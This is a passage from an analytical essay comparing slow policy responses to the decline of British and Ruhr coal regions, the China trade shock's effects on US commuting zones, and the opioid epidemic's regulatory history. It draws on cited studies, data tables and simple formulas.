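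By most other measures the coalfields are still behind. They have 57 jobs for every 100 residents of working age, compared with 75 in Britain. Full-time workers who live there earn 6 to 7% less an hour than the average. Official unemployment is 3.7%, no worse than elsewhere, but about one working-age adult in six claims an out-of-work benefit. Fothergill and colleagues estimate that 90,000 more residents would need to be in work to reach the national employment rate, up from 80,000 in 2018.

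The averages cover very different places. Fothergill and colleagues compared four pit villages, and the best and worst were Aylesham in Kent and Maerdy in south Wales:

| | Aylesham | Maerdy | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–64 in work | 76% | 53% | 71% |
| Adults aged 16–64 on out-of-work benefits | 14% | 38% | 13% |
| Residents in bad or very bad health | 6% | 18% | 5% |

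The Kent village of Aylesham has had some well-regarded community projects, but its colliery site is one of the few in the country that nobody has restored. Fothergill and colleagues think the village recovered mainly because the Kent coalfield was small and neighbouring towns still had jobs. In south Wales, every village in a valley was losing its pit at about the same time. If Fothergill and colleagues are right, location mattered more to these places than regeneration money.

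More recent accounts are also bleak. According to Nation.Cymru's *Former industrial areas of the UK remain in decline* (2025), the Social Mobility Commission, an official advisory body, found "entrenched disadvantage" going back some 50 years in former industrial and mining communities. University of Staffordshire's *Legacy of ‘inequality and deprivation’ in former coal mining communities* describes a study of six coalfield areas by researchers from three universities, who blame successive governments and want a long-term industrial policy.

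### Sixty years of managed closure in the Ruhr

In 1957 the mines of the Ruhr employed more than 500,000 people and produced over 120 million tonnes of coal. A crisis began in February 1958, after the government had freed coal prices, and cheap foreign coal and oil took over the market. *Structural change in coal regions* (Reitzenstein, Popp and colleagues, 2022) found that mining employment more than halved within ten years. Unemployment nevertheless stayed fairly low.

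Part of the reason was luck, because the steel industry was booming and hired most of the miners, and the rest was policy. Storchmann's *The Rise and Fall of German Hard Coal Subsidies* dates the industry's heavy dependence on subsidies to the 1958 crisis, so the response took a year or two at most. Older miners could retire early. Coal Transitions' *Analysis of the historical structural change* describes the guiding idea of those years as "no miner shall be unemployed". In 1968, under government pressure, most of the mining companies merged into one, Ruhrkohle AG. A single owner could close the worst pits first and move their miners to better ones, which competing companies had no reason to do.

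In the 1970s oil and steel went into crisis as well, and ex-miners could no longer count on finding jobs at the steelworks. Unemployment in the Ruhr climbed to more than 15% in 1987–88, compared with 8.4% in West Germany as a whole. Subsidies kept the remaining pits open. In 2007 the federal government agreed on a final date, and the last mine closed on 21 December 2018.

Oei (2020), an energy economist, estimates that Germany's direct and indirect subsidies to hard coal came to at least €330 billion, or about €5.5 billion a year over sixty years. Towards the end, a tonne cost about €250 to mine and sold for about €80. According to Wehrmann (2018), in *Foundation says it can cover hard coal’s “eternity costs” after phase-out*, a foundation was set up to pay for pumping water out of the old mines and stabilising the ground, which will cost at least €220 million a year forever.

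This spending let the Ruhr avoid compulsory redundancies in mining. Despite the loss of almost 500,000 mining jobs, the total number of jobs in the region stayed nearly constant. The region had no university until 1965, but by 2017 more than 270,000 people were studying there. According to *Betterment without Airs*, a study of the region, the Ruhr came through deindustrialisation better than other old industrial regions, though with above-average unemployment. In 2015 the rate was still 11.5%, compared with 8.6% in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes the Ruhr.

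Critics argue that the subsidies also kept new industry out. The German Environment Agency (2021) sorts the region's policies into preserving, reactive and forward-looking ones, and the early ones were mostly preserving. Reitzenstein and colleagues explain that politicians, companies and unions long saw the decline as a temporary crisis, so they modernised the mines and looked for one big industry to replace coal, although the region needed many smaller ones. Policy changed only at the end of the 1980s, about thirty years after the crisis began.

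There is direct evidence of obstruction. Mining and steel companies owned much of the land and refused to release unused sites because they feared that new employers would lure away their skilled workers. LWL's *Opel Kadett A rollen aus dem Werk in Bochum*, from a regional authority's history website, describes how the state government and the city of Bochum had to negotiate in secret with the carmaker Opel. Opel then built its largest European factory on the site of a former colliery and made cars there until 2014, four years before the last mine closed. The south of the Ruhr, where the change began earlier, is well ahead of the north today, which fits the argument.

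Coal subsidies probably slowed the arrival of new industry in the Ruhr, but the British coalfields suggest that closing the mines sooner would not have been enough to attract it. North Rhine-Westphalia was already offering newcomers tax breaks, cheap land and 4% loans in the 1960s, and Time's *West Germany* counted more than 100 foreign firms that had settled in the Ruhr since 1961. More important, if subsidised coal was what kept new employers away, they should have come quickly to places where the old industry had closed, but they did not come quickly to Maerdy or Youngstown.

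Germany also closed mines rapidly in Lusatia, a brown-coal region in the former East Germany, where direct mining jobs fell from 80,000 to 8,000 between 1990 and 1999. Unemployment in the mining region reached 20%, and the population fell by 18% between 1995 and 2015. Much of the rest of East German industry collapsed at the same time, so comparing Lusatia with the Ruhr overstates what the Ruhr's subsidies achieved. Reitzenstein and colleagues nevertheless think that most coal regions facing closure today are closer to Lusatia's position, because few are large cities in an economic boom.

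### Dates and outcomes

The table uses population as the main measure of harm for Youngstown, incapacity claims for Britain and the unemployment rate for the Ruhr.

| | Onset | First binding measure | Response lag | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel towns | 1977 | 1988, notice of mass layoffs | 11 years | None by 2017 |
| British coalfields | 1985 | 1998, Task Force and the funding after it | 13 years | Early 2000s |
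| The Ruhr | 1958 | About 1958, subsidies | 0–2 years | About 1988 |

The length of each lag depends on which measures count as aimed at the harm. If the American reference price for steel counts, the American lag falls to a year, but that measure protected companies and offered workers nothing like the German promise to miners. Britain's lag is also short on a generous reading that counts the job-creation company the National Coal Board started in 1984. The Ruhr's near-zero lag makes its response look better than it was, because the early subsidies were meant for a crisis that officials expected to pass.

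The American steel towns belong under the third of the five outcomes, in which people oppose a harm and someone blocks the response. Residents noticed the harm immediately, and Congress had a bill within a year, but the law that finally passed, after eleven years and a veto, required employers to give two months' notice. The blocked worker takeovers were not necessarily a good response, since they might well have failed against the same foreign competition.

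Britain fits the fourth outcome, in which a measure fails or moves the harm elsewhere. The miners' opposition failed in 1985, and the benefits system then moved people who had lost work from the unemployment count to the incapacity rolls, where they attracted far less attention. Incapacity claims began to fall a few years after the Task Force, but job growth and stricter benefit rules account for much of the decline.

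Of the three, the Ruhr came closest to correcting the harm. Its policies prevented the mass layoffs that caused most of the damage in the United States and Britain, though they did not save the industry or bring unemployment down to the national level. A steel boom helped in the first decade, and the policies cost more than most governments would agree to spend on one industry.

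## The China trade shock

American steelworkers waited eleven years for a law that gave them two months' notice of a closure. When Chinese imports began to close American factories in the 2000s, the federal government already had two laws for this kind of harm, so if the response was slow again, the lack of a law was not the reason. One law funded payments and retraining for workers who lost their jobs to trade, and the other let the president raise tariffs on a sudden surge of Chinese goods.

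China opened up to foreign trade and investment in the early 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Slides published by Brookings (2021) divide the shock into a start (1991–2000), an intensification (2001–2010) and a stabilisation (2010–2019). *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Chinese goods made up 0.7% of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, after which the share levelled off. The shock was fast for a slowly accumulating harm, but it reached people as a long series of separate lay-offs.

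Most economists had expected little trouble because they assumed, as with coal, that workers would move and spread the loss widely. A furniture factory closing in North Hickory, North Carolina, would then hurt its own workers hardly more than it hurt people with similar skills in Houston or Miami. Japan's export surge of 1975–85 had not lowered employment rates in the American areas it hit, although those areas were richer and better educated than the ones that later competed with China. But by 2000, economists had also shown that workers who lose their jobs in mass lay-offs tend to earn permanently less, and that people with less education rarely move away after a local downturn.

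### How to measure a place's exposure

As they did for coal, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared commuting zones, of which the continental United States has 722. For each industry, they divided the growth in US imports from China by the initial size of the American market for its goods. They then averaged these ratios for each zone, weighting every industry by its share of the zone's jobs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the share of zone $i$'s jobs that were in industry $j$ in 2000, $\Delta M_j$ the growth in imports from China, and $Y_j$, $M_j$ and $X_j$ the industry's initial American production, imports and exports. The zone's exposure, in percentage points, is

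$$E_i=100\sum_j s_{ij}\,\frac{\Delta M_j}{Y_j+M_j-X_j}$$

Suppose two zones have 100,000 jobs each, 15,000 of them in factories. In the first, 10,000 people make furniture and 5,000 make clothes. If Chinese imports grow by 30% of the American furniture market and 20% of the clothing market, the zone's exposure is 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 points. In the second, all 15,000 factory workers make food products, where Chinese imports grow by only 1% of the market, so its exposure is 0.15 points. Autor and colleagues adjust for the share of jobs in manufacturing, so they are comparing equally industrial places like these two. A decline that hit all factories alike would not show up as an effect of China.

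Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would add factory jobs too and hide some of the harm. To isolate the increase caused by China's growing capacity, the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to predict American imports from China. If Chinese furniture sales jump in all eight countries at once, the cause is probably in China, not in American demand.

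Between 2000 and 2012, exposure grew by an average of 0.89 points per decade. The increase was 0.51 points for a zone at the 25th percentile, 1.17 for one at the 75th, and 4.4 for North Hickory.

### What remained in 2019

The surge in imports from China levelled off around 2010, and production did not just shift to poorer countries nearby. China supplied 23.4% of US manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, while the share from Bangladesh and the poorer countries of Southeast Asia rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%. Researchers therefore had nearly a decade to see whether the damaged places recovered.

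The areas exposed to Chinese imports had mostly not recovered by 2019. Autor and colleagues estimate that each point of exposure lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by 1.79 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. At the average exposure of 0.89, that is a loss of 1.59 points, or 59% of the actual fall. The estimate from Census data is 51%. Averaging the two, they attribute about 55% of the fall to Chinese competition, and 86% of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate. The damage to factory employment kept growing for some years after the import surge levelled off.

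Income per person also grew about 1.8 percentage points less over 2000–2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government payments to the exposed zones rose but replaced only a small part of the lost income. Most of the increase came through Social Security and Medicare, which support retired people and those officially unable to work, while spending on means-tested programmes for the poor barely rose in response. The state helped people mainly once they had left the labour force, much as in the British coalfields.

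Places differed widely around this average. Raleigh-Cary, also in North Carolina, had an exposure of 3.4, not far below North Hickory's 4.4. But 34% of Raleigh-Cary's working-age residents had a degree and 17% worked in manufacturing, compared with 16% and 43% in North Hickory. Across the country, exposed zones with many graduates lost factory jobs but eventually had a higher employment rate, partly because some people moved away. Exposed zones with few graduates lost other jobs along with the factory jobs, and people stayed.

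Very little of this looked like the adjustment economists had expected. Only foreign-born workers and Americans aged 25 to 39 left exposed zones in noticeable numbers. Other studies found lower marriage rates, more children in poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol, especially among young men.

### New jobs for other people

A place can recover even if the people who were hurt there do not, so the 2025 study followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019, using payroll records from 43 states linked to census and tax data. The table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. The changes in jobs are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

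| | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had more than made up for their lost jobs, but a smaller share of their residents worked. This is possible because their working-age population had grown faster than elsewhere. The gap in the employment rate is less certain by then, with a standard error of 0.59 points, so the data cannot quite rule out that it had closed.

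Autor and colleagues found that the new jobs went mostly to young adults who had been under working age when the shock began and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Women, college graduates and native-born Hispanics gained most. The jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, generally industries that pay less than manufacturing for the same kind of worker. In 2000, 84% of factory workers were in industries that paid above average for the same kind of worker, compared with 39% of other workers.

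The people who had worked in the factories did worse. By 2010, their employment rate in exposed zones had fallen by almost one percentage point for each standard deviation of exposure, and it then mostly caught up with that of factory workers elsewhere. But they had moved into lower-paying industries, and those who had started on low wages were much less likely to climb into the top third of earners. They were also less likely than factory workers elsewhere to have found a job in another commuting zone, the reverse of what standard models predict. After counting gains in other sectors, Black workers without a degree lost nearly as many jobs as white workers without a degree, although white workers held more than seven times as many factory jobs in 2000.

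The 2021 study found no clear change in the working-age population of exposed zones, or a slight decline, while the 2025 study found growth of 5%, or 3% after further adjustments. They use different adjustments and partly different data. The job recovery depends on which population estimate is right, and that remains unsettled. Both studies found that the employment rate stayed lower in exposed zones, and the 2025 evidence on former factory workers does not depend on how many newcomers arrived.

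### Is the estimate too large?

Several economists think the damage has been overstated. The most basic problem is that the method compares places with one another, so it misses any effect of Chinese imports that raised or lowered incomes everywhere by the same amount. It can show that North Hickory lost more than Houston, but estimating the national total of lost jobs requires further assumptions. The often-quoted estimate that up to 2 million jobs disappeared is uncertain for this reason.

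Others argue that the American economy destroys and creates millions of jobs every year, or that robots and other low-wage countries would have closed the factories anyway. Autor and colleagues answer that the commuting zones most exposed to automation were mostly not the ones exposed to China, and that technological change did not suddenly speed up after 2001. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that automation caused these particular losses, but it is less helpful for judging how long the factories would have lasted without China, since some might have closed ten years later.

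The damage in the United States was also partly due to how little it sold to China in return. American imports from China grew by $292 billion between 2000 and 2012, about four times as much as American exports to China did. Germany's exports to China grew alongside its imports, so gains in its exporting regions offset losses elsewhere.

The shock also made goods cheaper, which benefited people across the country and at every income level. Economists using models of the whole economy estimate that the average American gained about 0.2% of real income from the shock. Jaravel and Sager measured prices directly and found much larger savings, equivalent to consumer prices about 1.25% lower. A similar study of Britain found effects half as large.

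Autor and colleagues compared these gains with the local losses. With an average gain of 0.22%, 223 commuting zones, home to a third of the population, ended up worse off. Doubling the gain reduces this to 173 zones with 16% of the population, and using the 1.25% price saving reduces it to 82 zones with 6%. Even under the assumption most favourable to trade, millions of people lived in places that trade had made poorer on average. The country as a whole almost certainly gained, so it could have afforded to compensate these people.

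### The programme that already existed

American politicians had foreseen this problem half a century earlier. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the idea of helping workers who lose their jobs to imports to 1954, when David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed it. The presidential commission he sat on rejected the proposal 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a similar bill, and as president he made Trade Adjustment Assistance part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lowered tariffs.

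The programme's terms looked generous, but the tariff commission that ran it certified no petitions until November 1969, seven years after the law passed. Workers could get up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including unemployment benefit, and another 26 weeks if they were in training. To qualify, they had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that these imports were the major cause of their lay-off. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, and the commission interpreted it even more strictly, rejecting all of the first 26 applications.

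In 1974 Congress loosened the test and required decisions within 60 days. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980 alone. In 1981 President Reagan proposed cuts and Congress passed them. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Applications also fell, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed.

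From then on, Congress tended to enlarge the programme when a president needed votes for a trade deal. As part of the North American Free Trade Agreement, it extended coverage to workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002, the year after China joined the WTO, Democrats insisted on an expansion in return for supporting new negotiating powers, and Congress added a tax credit for health insurance. But in 2004–06 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At that rate, covering 2 million people would have taken about 15 years, even if everyone covered had lost their job to competition from China.

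In 2009 Congress made the largest expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance since the 1970s, adding workers in service industries and paying allowances for up to two and a half years of training. About 280,000 workers qualified in the 2010 fiscal year, partly because of the recession. Aid to whole communities, which North Hickory might have used, stayed tiny. One fund for places hurt by the North American agreement received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out. Congress extended Trade Adjustment Assistance again in 2015 but let it lapse in 2022, and since then it has served only workers approved earlier.

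Few people fought hard for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Unions called it "burial insurance" and preferred to keep the jobs, while business groups and conservatives considered it wasteful. Officials spent much of their effort screening out workers who had lost their jobs for other reasons, which delayed help for those who qualified, sometimes by years.

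A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department compared workers who received the aid with similar unemployed workers. After four years, the recipients had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up the wages they missed while training. Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. However, the four years fell during a deep recession and may have been too few for training to pay off. The recipients may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not observe.

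In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman found a way around that last problem. Some officials approve far more petitions than others, even within the same industry, and which official a group of workers gets is close to random. Comparing workers assigned to lenient and strict officials over 20 years of data, Hyman found that those who received aid and retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while they trained. The gains faded with time only in states where training was short. The near-random assignment makes his method more convincing than Mathematica's, although it measures the effect only for petitions that a lenient official would approve and a strict one would deny.

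Hyman and two colleagues later studied wage insurance, which pays workers over 50 part of the difference when a new job pays less than their old one. It raised their earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more money than it cost. So the programme probably helped the people it reached, but it reached so few that Autor and colleagues called its effect on income per person in exposed areas "vanishingly small".

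### Seven petitions against Chinese goods

The government could also have slowed the imports. When China joined the WTO, it agreed that until December 2013 other members could restrict surges of Chinese goods on easier terms than usual. Countries normally have to show "serious injury" to their industry and restrict the product wherever it comes from. For Chinese goods, they had to show only "material injury", a lower standard, and could restrict imports from China alone.

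Congress put this power into American law in October 2000, before the surge, as Section 421 of the Trade Act of 1974. An industry or a union could file a petition, the US International Trade Commission would investigate, and the president would decide whether to grant relief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Tire Imports*, the commission investigated six petitions before 2009 and found market disruption from Chinese imports in four cases. President George W. Bush declined to grant relief in any of the four.

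In April 2009 the steelworkers' union filed the seventh petition, over car tyres. The commission voted 4–2 that imports were disrupting the market, and in September President Obama added 35 percentage points to the tariff for the first year, 30 for the second and 25 for the third. China complained to the WTO and lost, first in the initial ruling and then on appeal. The tool was therefore lawful, and it produced a tariff within five months of the petition, but by 2009 China's share of the American market had already levelled off.

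Nobody knows how many jobs earlier tariffs would have saved. A tariff on Chinese goods alone may shift orders to another low-wage country, and tariffs raise prices for buyers, including factories that use the goods as parts. At most, temporary tariffs could have spread the losses over more years, giving more workers time to retire or find other work before their plant closed, as subsidies had done for miners in the Ruhr. President Bush may have judged tariffs too costly, but the Americans harmed by his decision against them were mostly in places like North Hickory.

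### Votes and tariffs

The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where officials had turned down a greater share of the workers who applied for adjustment assistance. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with many successful applications made fewer requests for tariff protection, while rejected applications had no such effect.

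Exposed areas also moved further apart politically. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that exposed majority-white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress, while exposed majority-minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Exposed counties also shifted towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. In 2016, Donald Trump did somewhat worse in counties where the government had approved more petitions for assistance. This is only a modest correlation, but it fits Margalit's result.

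In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration cited the damage from the shock to justify high tariffs on Chinese goods. Prices in the United States rose, and China and other countries retaliated. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck, compared areas by how much protection their industries gained. They found that the tariffs had no effect on employment in the protected industries, and that the retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020.

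The failure of the 2018 tariffs does not prove that Section 421 would have failed in 2003, the year that matters for judging the response. By 2018 the furniture plants had closed, their owners had sold the machines, and the workers had aged or moved to other jobs. Tariffs imposed while the plants were still open could have had a different effect.

### Used to the harm, or not heard?

The harm is best dated from 2001, when imports from China began to rise steeply, although Chinese competition had already eliminated some jobs in the 1990s. Recognition came in 2013, when Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their first study of commuting zones. The Trade Commission had identified the cause years earlier, but only for one product at a time.

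The first binding measure is harder to date, because the laws were older than the harm and counting them would make the response lag negative. The fairest date is 2009, when the government first used its tariff power against a surge in imports from China and enlarged Trade Adjustment Assistance partly because of Chinese imports. That gives a lag of eight years, during which most of the growth in imports took place. Counting the 2002 expansion of the assistance programme would shorten the lag to one year, but that expansion was part of a bargain over future trade deals and left most of the workers without help. The evidence for a turning point is mixed. The number of jobs in exposed zones began to recover after 2010, but manufacturing employment was still falling in 2019 and the employment rate had recovered only slightly.

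Until 2009 the response was blocked, as it was in the American steel towns. After that it was closer to a failed response, because the measures were too small, too late or aimed at jobs that no longer existed. The lag was eight years, compared with eleven for the steel towns. The delay was political, since the tyre tariff shows that a president who wanted to act could do so within months.

There is little sign that the workers had got used to the harm. They applied for assistance, their unions and employers petitioned for tariffs, and many voted against the party in power. The people who failed to notice the harm were mostly economists and officials, and habituation explains their failure poorly too. They had expected the losses to spread thinly, and for years the national averages gave them little reason to look at individual towns.

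On Diamond's account of blocked responses, the factory workers should have won, since their losses were large and each shopper saved little. But multinational companies were also a small group with a great deal to gain. Between 1995 and 2005, plants working for them produced 55% of China's manufacturing exports, and much of the decline in American factory employment after 1990 was in plants whose owners were expanding abroad. These companies stayed in business and could keep lobbying, which is harder for laid-off workers once they scatter.

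The next generation may yet get used to the change. Someone who took a first job in a North Hickory clinic in 2015 has probably never worked in a furniture factory and may not think of factory wages as something the town has lost. This would be the shifting baseline Pauly described in fisheries, applied to pay. But no one has asked these younger workers what they think a normal job in their town should pay.

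## The opioid epidemic

Job losses were probably not the main cause of the opioid epidemic, although American areas that lost factories to Chinese imports also had more deaths from drugs. Opioids are morphine-like drugs that relieve pain but are addictive, and too large a dose stops breathing. American doctors began prescribing them far more freely in the mid-1990s, and overdose deaths rose in most years until 2023. States record the cause of every death, so these victims stayed in the main statistic, unlike the jobless miners of the British coalfields.

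### Thirty years of deaths and responses

In January 1996, Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. Each tablet held a large dose, enough to relieve pain for twelve hours, and anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. Purdue marketed the drug to family doctors for long-lasting pain unrelated to cancer, which doctors had rarely treated with strong opioids. Prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001 (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*).

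Warnings about OxyContin came early. Reports of widespread abuse were circulating by 2000, and West Virginia sued the drug's maker in June 2001. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that 400,000 Americans had taken OxyContin for non-medical reasons by 1999 and 2.8 million by 2003.

The table lists the main responses and the number of people who died of overdoses in the year of each. The counts include deaths from all drugs, because death certificates often omit the type of drug. The figures for 2003 to 2017 come from *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023* (Garnett and Miniño, 2024), and the rest come from other publications by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

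| Year | Event | Overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Purdue launches OxyContin | About 17,000 (in 1999) |
| 2003 | FDA warns Purdue over its advertisements | 25,785 |
| 2007 | Purdue affiliate pleads guilty over its marketing | 36,010 |
| 2010 | Purdue replaces OxyContin with a tablet that is harder to crush | 38,329 |
| 2011 | CDC calls painkiller overdoses an epidemic | 41,340 |
| 2016 | CDC publishes a prescribing guideline | 63,632 |
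| 2017 | Federal government declares a public health emergency | 70,237 |
| 2018 | Congress passes the SUPPORT Act, which widens access to treatment | 67,367 |
| 2023 | Deaths start a lasting fall | 105,007 |
| 2025 | | 69,973 (provisional) |

Several of these responses were weaker than they look in a table. The 2007 case cost Purdue a little over $600 million in fines, about a fifth of what it earned from OxyContin in 2010 alone. The CDC's November 2011 report on the painkiller epidemic used death records that ended in 2008. The agency's 2016 guideline was only advice to doctors. Prescribing was already falling by then, and *Preventing opioid misuse and addiction* (Caulkins and Humphreys, 2020) found that the guideline sped up the fall only modestly.

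### What the Food and Drug Administration did

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995 for moderate to severe pain that needed an opioid for more than a few days. It also let Purdue print on the label that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug, and Purdue made that sentence central to its sales campaign. In July 2001 the label gained a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind, that crushing the tablets could be fatal. The approved use now covered people who needed round-the-clock relief for an extended period.

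Jenkins (2002), who ran the FDA's office of new drugs, defended this record before a Senate committee. The agency had judged OxyContin partly by MS Contin, a slow-release morphine that Purdue had sold for years with few reports of abuse. Officials knew that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, and the original label warned against it, but nobody had suggested that crushing would become widespread. The law generally barred the agency from vetting advertisements before they ran, so it could object only afterwards, as it did in May 2000 to a misleading advertisement in a medical journal. In January 2002, its outside advisers warned that restrictions would probably hurt patients in real pain.

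This defence is partly fair, since few regulators can foresee a new way to abuse a drug. But it is mostly about people who crushed tablets, and has little bearing on people who became addicted to pills their doctors prescribed. Caulkins and Humphreys cite a study in which almost 5% of adults new to opioids were diagnosed with an addiction within four years of their first prescription.

*How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis* (2020), by Kolodny, a doctor who testifies for states and counties suing opioid makers, is much harsher. He thinks the FDA should have approved OxyContin only for uses such as severe pain at the end of life. He argues that there was only one adequate trial, which lasted two weeks and involved arthritis patients, while Jenkins counted two trials. Eight of the ten experts who advised against narrowing the label in 2002 had financial ties to drug companies, and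 the two main reviewers of OxyContin later went to work for Purdue. None of this proves that anyone acted in bad faith, but the experts who advised against narrowing the label were hardly neutral.

The effect of the 2001 label change is still disputed. Alpert and colleagues think it enlarged the market by giving official backing to long-term use. Purdue Pharma (2019) maintained that it narrowed the market, since the old label had set no upper limit on the length of treatment. Purdue has a point about the wording, because the new label did exclude some short-term uses. But it also described exactly the long-term patients the company wanted, and no long trial had shown that the drug worked for them.

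Congress gave the FDA the power to impose safety programmes on drug makers in 2007. The agency used it for long-acting opioids as a class in July 2012, but doctors could still choose whether to take the training. The FDA acknowledged that more than a decade of earlier risk programmes had not controlled abuse and overdose. Meanwhile, it kept approving new opioids. *Timeline of FDA Approval of Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2016), from Senator Markey's office, lists eleven supposedly harder-to-abuse products since 2010, only four of which had gone to outside advisers. In July 2025, almost thirty years after approving OxyContin, the FDA (2025) ordered manufacturers to strengthen the label on the risks of long-term use.

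### The states with paper forms

When OxyContin arrived, doctors in California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had to write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs on special state forms in triplicate. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities. California had started this in 1939. In 2001 only 58% of its doctors had asked for the forms, so the rest could not prescribe these drugs.

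Before the launch, Purdue's market researchers found that doctors in these states disliked the paperwork and feared government scrutiny, and they recommended selling OxyContin only in other states. Alpert and colleagues obtained the company's documents from court cases and saw that the forms had created a natural experiment. The states had adopted the forms years before OxyContin came to market, so the epidemic cannot have influenced their decision.

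Comparing death rates directly would mislead, because the five states had more overdoses than the others before 1996, partly from cocaine. The researchers compared changes instead. Let $N$ be the average yearly overdose deaths per 100,000 people in states without the forms and $T$ the same rate in states with them. The effect of the greater exposure to OxyContin is

$$\delta=(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})-(T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}})$$

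where "before" means 1991–1995. Between 1996 and 2000 the states without forms averaged 5.46 deaths per 100,000 and $\delta$ was 1.29. Had they behaved like the five states with forms, they would have had 4.17, so the real figure was 31% higher. The gap then widened:

| Period | Extra deaths per 100,000 a year | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
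| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

States without the forms would have had about 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period, and 45% fewer from opioids, if they had used the forms at the launch.

Five states are a small sample, and four of them are very large, so something else about big states might explain the result. Alpert and colleagues compared those four with the four largest other states and found an even bigger gap. Deaths also grew more slowly in each of the five than in nearly all its neighbours. Their best check used hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms did not cover at the time. States with and without forms received almost identical amounts of it, while the states without forms received more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person in 2000. If the difference came from less pain, less despair or more careful doctors in the five states, they should have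 used less hydrocodone too.

Alpert and colleagues conclude that the difference lasted because of marketing. Purdue sent its sales staff to the doctors who already prescribed most, so states it neglected in 1996 kept getting fewer visits. Alpert and colleagues lack figures for Purdue's early spending in each state, but between 2013 and 2016 doctors in the other states received 44 to 71% more in OxyContin-related payments per resident than doctors in the five. The forms do not explain why the difference lasted, because all five states had dropped them by 2004. Indiana and Michigan had dropped theirs in 1994, and deaths there grew just as fast as in states that had never had the forms.

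So a paperwork rule that predated the harm probably saved thousands of lives, and the states abolished it while deaths were rising. Most replaced it with electronic monitoring, which doctors noticed less. In 1999 Purdue had budgeted $750,000 for a programme to influence the rules in these states. The forms also had a drawback, since a doctor without them could not prescribe a strong opioid to a patient who needed it.

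### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was harder to crush. Many people who were already addicted still wanted opioids and switched to heroin. Studies by Alpert, Evans and other co-authors found that heroin deaths grew faster after 2010 in states where more people had misused OxyContin.

Deaths in states with and without forms diverged in the same sequence. Until 2010 the two groups differed only in deaths from the type of opioid that includes OxyContin. A gap in heroin deaths then opened, though it could be due to chance, and from 2014 there was a sharp gap in deaths from fentanyl and similar synthetic drugs. Fentanyl is much stronger than heroin and much cheaper to make. Caulkins and Humphreys explain that dealers mixed it into heroin to save money, at first without demand from users, who could no longer tell how strong a dose was.

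This is an example of what Rimányi and colleagues call market adaptation. Similarly, according to Dasgupta's *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (2026), a 2018 Chinese ban on fentanyl production encouraged producers to move to Mexico.

The reformulation was not necessarily a mistake. Harder-to-crush tablets and the fall in prescribing after about 2012 probably kept some people from starting, but the benefit of preventing an addiction comes late. In one study that Alpert and colleagues cite, drug users who died had typically been injecting for 7.7 years. As with asbestos, even stopping every new case at once would have left years of deaths from the old ones. The reformulation was not accompanied by enough treatment for people who had lost their usual supply.

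### Why deaths began to fall in 2023

The twelve-month count of overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in August 2023 and fell about 40%, to 66,937, by April 2026. These counts are provisional and run somewhat above the final ones. The CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) put the total for 2025 at 69,973. Dasgupta, who runs a drug-testing laboratory at the University of North Carolina, calls the fall since 2023 the only enduring decline in half a century. He also points out that another quarter of a million people have died since the peak.

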